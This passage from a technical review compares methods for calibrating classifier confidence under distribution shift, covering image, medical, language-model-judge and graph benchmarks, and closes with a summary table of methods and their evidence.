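
Averages over several targets need care too. Suppose two models each give every prediction the same confidence, and two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy, hospital A | Accuracy, hospital B | ECE on pooled patients | Average of the two ECEs |
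|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 70% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Pooling the patients hides model 1's errors completely. Averaging the two ECEs shows the size of the errors but not their direction, so the models look equally bad. Lowering every confidence to 80% would fix model 2, but no single confidence can reduce model 1's average error. A comparison should therefore report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each target, or at least how often a method does worse than no correction.

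### Eight natural image shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. They did not propose a method of their own, and they avoided digital corruptions:

| Task | Classes | What differs in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 photographs | 17 | Subtypes within each class |
| Entity30 photographs | 30 | Subtypes within each class |
| Camera-trap photographs | 182 | Location and class proportions |
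| DomainNet photographs | 345 | Image type, such as sketches or clip art, and class proportions |
| Tumours in tissue images | 2 | Staining |
| Disease on chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, population and prevalence |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Scanner, population and prevalence |
| Breast density on mammograms | 4 | Scanner |

For each task, the tests covered six architectures trained from random weights and four fine-tuned pretrained models, plus a fifth pretrained model for the four medical tasks. Each was trained with five losses: ordinary NLL, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularization, and the last two combined. This gave 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones, or 420 in total.

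The study compares ten post-hoc variants built on temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two called IROVaTS, and Kim and Kwon's energy method. It fits each variant with and without texture photographs, which separates the benefit of the energy method from that of the extra images. It also tests adding DAC, a distance-based method, to the other corrections.

The corrections that used texture photographs gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, with every training loss and by both ECE and Brier score. The difference between using and not using the photographs was statistically significant, but the differences among the corrections that used them were not. Plain temperature scaling with the photographs was at least as good as the energy method.

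The photographs helped whether or not they resembled the images in the task, which suggests that they work mainly by lowering confidence. The temperature fit treats each photograph as belonging equally to every class. In the earlier two-class example with a constant margin of 4, adding one texture photograph for every ten source images raises the temperature from 1.36 to 1.74 and lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.91. On a target with 75% accuracy, this reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 points to 16, but it creates a 4-point gap on the source.

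Roschewitz and colleagues used this one-to-ten ratio throughout. They chose it after comparing several ratios on source and shifted test sets, so the results for texture photographs may be slightly optimistic. The best ratio varied between tasks.

### The price on source data

A trade-off between source and target calibration appeared on five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, tissue images, chest X-rays and eye disease. It was clearest in ECE.

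Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model will receive shifted data and on the error measure. In the constant-margin example, lowering ECE by one point on the target raises it by one point on the source, so the photographs help overall only if more than half the inputs are shifted. The Brier score squares the gaps, so shrinking a large gap on the target lowers the score much more than opening a small gap on the source raises it. By that measure, the photographs help once about 10% of inputs are shifted. This may be why the trade-off was less visible in the Brier score.

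Training losses involve the same trade-off. Among uncorrected networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest target ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. It halved ECE relative to ordinary training on Living17 and Entity30. Neither technique alone was as consistent. For fine-tuned models, the combination was also best on six tasks, though often with worse source calibration. After post-hoc correction, no loss consistently beat the ordinary one, so anyone who can fit a correction has little reason to change the loss.

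Starting from a pretrained model improved calibration with every correction, and model size doesn't explain the improvement. A vision transformer fine-tuned from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, and among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

Ensembles also outperformed single models with every correction Roschewitz and colleagues used. On five tasks, calibrating before averaging gave a lower ECE on the target but a higher ECE on the source than calibrating after averaging.

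The texture photographs often made ensembles less well calibrated. They raised target ECE on eye disease, mammograms and tissue images, and worsened calibration even more on source data. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the photographs probably made these ensembles underconfident. The best results overall came from fine-tuning the models, scaling each with an ordinary temperature fitted on source data, and then averaging them.

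### Corruptions and natural shifts

Adding DAC almost always helped on artificial corruptions, but its effect on natural shifts varied by dataset. It helped substantially with mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue images, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays.

Corruptions usually make images both less like the training data and harder to classify, but a new scanner or patient population may have only one of these effects. A calibration method's success on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that it will work under natural shifts.

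The study leaves out every method that learns from unlabelled target inputs, including importance weighting, pseudo-labels and label shift correction. It also omits an oracle temperature and multi-domain penalties such as CLOvE. Its main results average over architectures and target sets, which can hide errors in opposite directions.

Other comparisons fill only part of this gap. Dong and colleagues included importance weighting and pseudo-labels in their 2026 digit benchmark, but they were testing their own loss function. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that existing methods for calibrating on an unlabelled target often fail, particularly when the target differs greatly from the source. The thesis also proposes a competing method.

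### Tissue images from other hospitals

Koyun tests a change of hospital without a change in what the labels mean, using Camelyon17 tissue images from five hospitals that share the same definition of a tumour. Each hospital serves as the source for each of the others, giving 20 pairs, and every hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal images. A temperature fitted on the source hospital raised the ECE on the target hospital in 16% of the combinations of model, hospital pair and amount of training data.

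In four other pairs, the meaning of the positive class also changes. For example, a classifier trained to find tumours in lymph nodes has to distinguish two kinds of colorectal polyp. Across these four pairs, a temperature fitted on source data worsened calibration in 61% of combinations. Most of the multiclass classifiers in the study had fitted temperatures below 1, which, as noted earlier, is a warning sign that scaling may worsen calibration.

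Extra source labels also had opposite effects in the two settings. They raised the target ECE in only 10 of 160 combinations of model and pair between hospitals, but in 28 of 32 when the label definition changed. A classifier that learns a distinction irrelevant to the target can become more confident about it as its training data grow. A classifier built on the pathology model GigaPath and trained on all the polyp labels was no better than chance at ranking lymph node images by their risk of tumour. Its ECE was 0.46 on those images and 0.04 on polyps.

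Whether extra labels raised ECE depended on how well the classifier ranked target images, measured by the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Extra labels raised ECE in at least 86% of combinations when this chance was below about 0.85, but in at most 8% when it was above. A hospital without diagnoses can't measure this chance, however, and among the Camelyon17 pairs only CLIP ever fell below 0.85. The comparison between models is also fragile, because changing the classifier's regularization strength almost completely reshuffled their ranking by uncorrected ECE.

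### Language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab's tests on text include two kinds of correction that the image study omits. The tests use eight language models to judge answers on eight kinds of task, from school mathematics to programming. This gives 448 transfers from one task to another across the eight models. The Brier score in this table uses only the probability of "correct", so a judge that always assigns 50% scores 0.25.

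| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Transfers with a worse Brier score than no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | Does not apply |
| Temperature from one other task | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature from all other tasks | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
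| Platt scaling with label shift correction by EM | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature from 16 target labels | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

Simple corrections transferred best, and using all the other tasks slightly improved the average score. But the two temperatures fitted without target labels did no better than always predicting 50%. The uncorrected judges were so overconfident that moving their probabilities towards 50% removed much of the penalty. Temperature scaling is therefore safer than the alternatives here, though it doesn't make the probabilities informative.

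Importance weighting made no difference on the real tasks, and Afrin and Shihab used artificial shifts to find out why. When they created a covariate shift with overlapping inputs, estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did. On the real tasks, the discriminator could tell source questions from target questions almost perfectly. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal, so the effective sample size was again high (23.9 out of 24) despite the lack of overlap.

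Label shift correction also worked on an artificial label shift, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, or to 0.173 with the true class proportions. On the real tasks, label shift correction was the only correction that did harm on average. These results show that both implementations can work when their assumptions hold, and that the assumptions did not hold between these tasks. The tests were small, with 24 source examples and 16 unlabelled target examples per transfer, so larger samples might change the size of the effects.

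Better judges had less to gain from source-fitted Platt scaling. Four newer open models started with an average Brier score of 0.299, and scaling made them slightly worse on average and harmed them in 55% of transfers. It also harmed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the test.

Training methods that improve calibration under shift in image classifiers may not do so in language models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained language models on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested their free-form answers on another, TriviaQA. Label smoothing, which had helped image classifiers under shift, gave calibration errors as high as 1.0. The paper's own method averaged 0.067, compared with 0.085 for models with standard preference training. The test used only one pair of datasets, and the developers of the winning method ran it.

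### The missing accuracy estimate

For graph networks, Bahi tests the missing step, estimating target accuracy without labels. Bahi's method, STAC, makes one estimate from Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold and another from how often the network's predictions agree after small changes to the graph. It then sets the temperature so that average confidence equals the lower estimate.

On an artificial graph where accuracy fell to 61%, this worked fairly well. ECE was 0.203 with no correction, 0.191 with a source-fitted temperature, 0.100 with STAC and 0.024 with the oracle temperature. Five real graphs gave a very different result:

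| Graph | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | STAC | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| Tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| Minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| Questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

STAC did worse than no correction on every graph, while the source-fitted temperature helped on four of them. On Amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%. It matched confidence to that estimate, so its ECE was almost exactly the size of the estimation error, about 43 points.

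Bahi concludes that estimating accuracy without labels is the central unresolved problem. The oracle column supports this, since a single temperature was nearly sufficient everywhere. However, Bahi created these shifts by adding noise to the nodes' features, and according to the earlier theory, one temperature can repair that kind of change. The oracle also did well when Bahi rewired some of the links, but a correct accuracy estimate might not be enough on natural shifts that affect some nodes more than others.

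### The methods side by side

This table combines these comparisons with the evidence from earlier sections. All the methods need labelled source data, so the second column lists only what else each one needs.

| Method | Additional data | Main assumption | Evidence on shifts the method was not tuned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-fitted temperature | None | Confidence falls as much as accuracy | Strong evidence that it often helps but rarely suffices; sometimes harmful |
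| Temperature fitted with unrelated images | Unrelated images | The shift calls for lower confidence | Good for single image classifiers, from one broad independent study; often costs source calibration |
| Temperature based on distance or energy | None for distance, unrelated images for energy | Unusual inputs are harder by a predictable amount | Good on corruptions, inconsistent on natural shifts |
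| Temperature from several domains | Several labelled domains | The target resembles the known domains | Moderate; gains on images and text, mostly in developers' own tests |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled target inputs | Fixed label rule and overlapping inputs | Good with true weights, contradictory with estimated ones |
| Pseudo-labels on mixed images | Unlabelled target inputs | Most errors lie near class boundaries | Promising, mostly from developers' tests; fails at low accuracy |
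| Matching an estimated accuracy | Unlabelled target inputs | The accuracy estimate is right | Mixed; large gains on adapted image networks, harmful on real graphs |
| Expectation consistency loss | Unlabelled target inputs | Error patterns learned from the source still apply | Limited to its developers' tests; large errors remain on hard shifts |
| Class-proportion correction | Unlabelled target inputs | Inputs within each class look the same | Good on artificial label shifts, harmful between text tasks |
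| Multi-domain calibration penalties | Several labelled domains | Spurious features vary across the training domains | Weak for calibration, because the main tests measured accuracy |
| Multicalibration | None | The shift changes only the mix of groups that the method can describe | Moderate for averages in survey data, little for deep networks |
| Deep ensembles | None, but several training runs | Members disagree where they are likely to be wrong | Strong for images, little benefit for fine-tuned text models |
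| Bayesian approximations | None | The prior suits unfamiliar inputs | Mixed; no single-network method was reliable across tasks |
| Label smoothing with entropy regularization | None | The shift causes overconfidence | Good for uncorrected image classifiers, little benefit after post-hoc correction |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model | A pretrained model | Pretraining gives features that still work on the target | Good on eight natural image shifts, less certain elsewhere |
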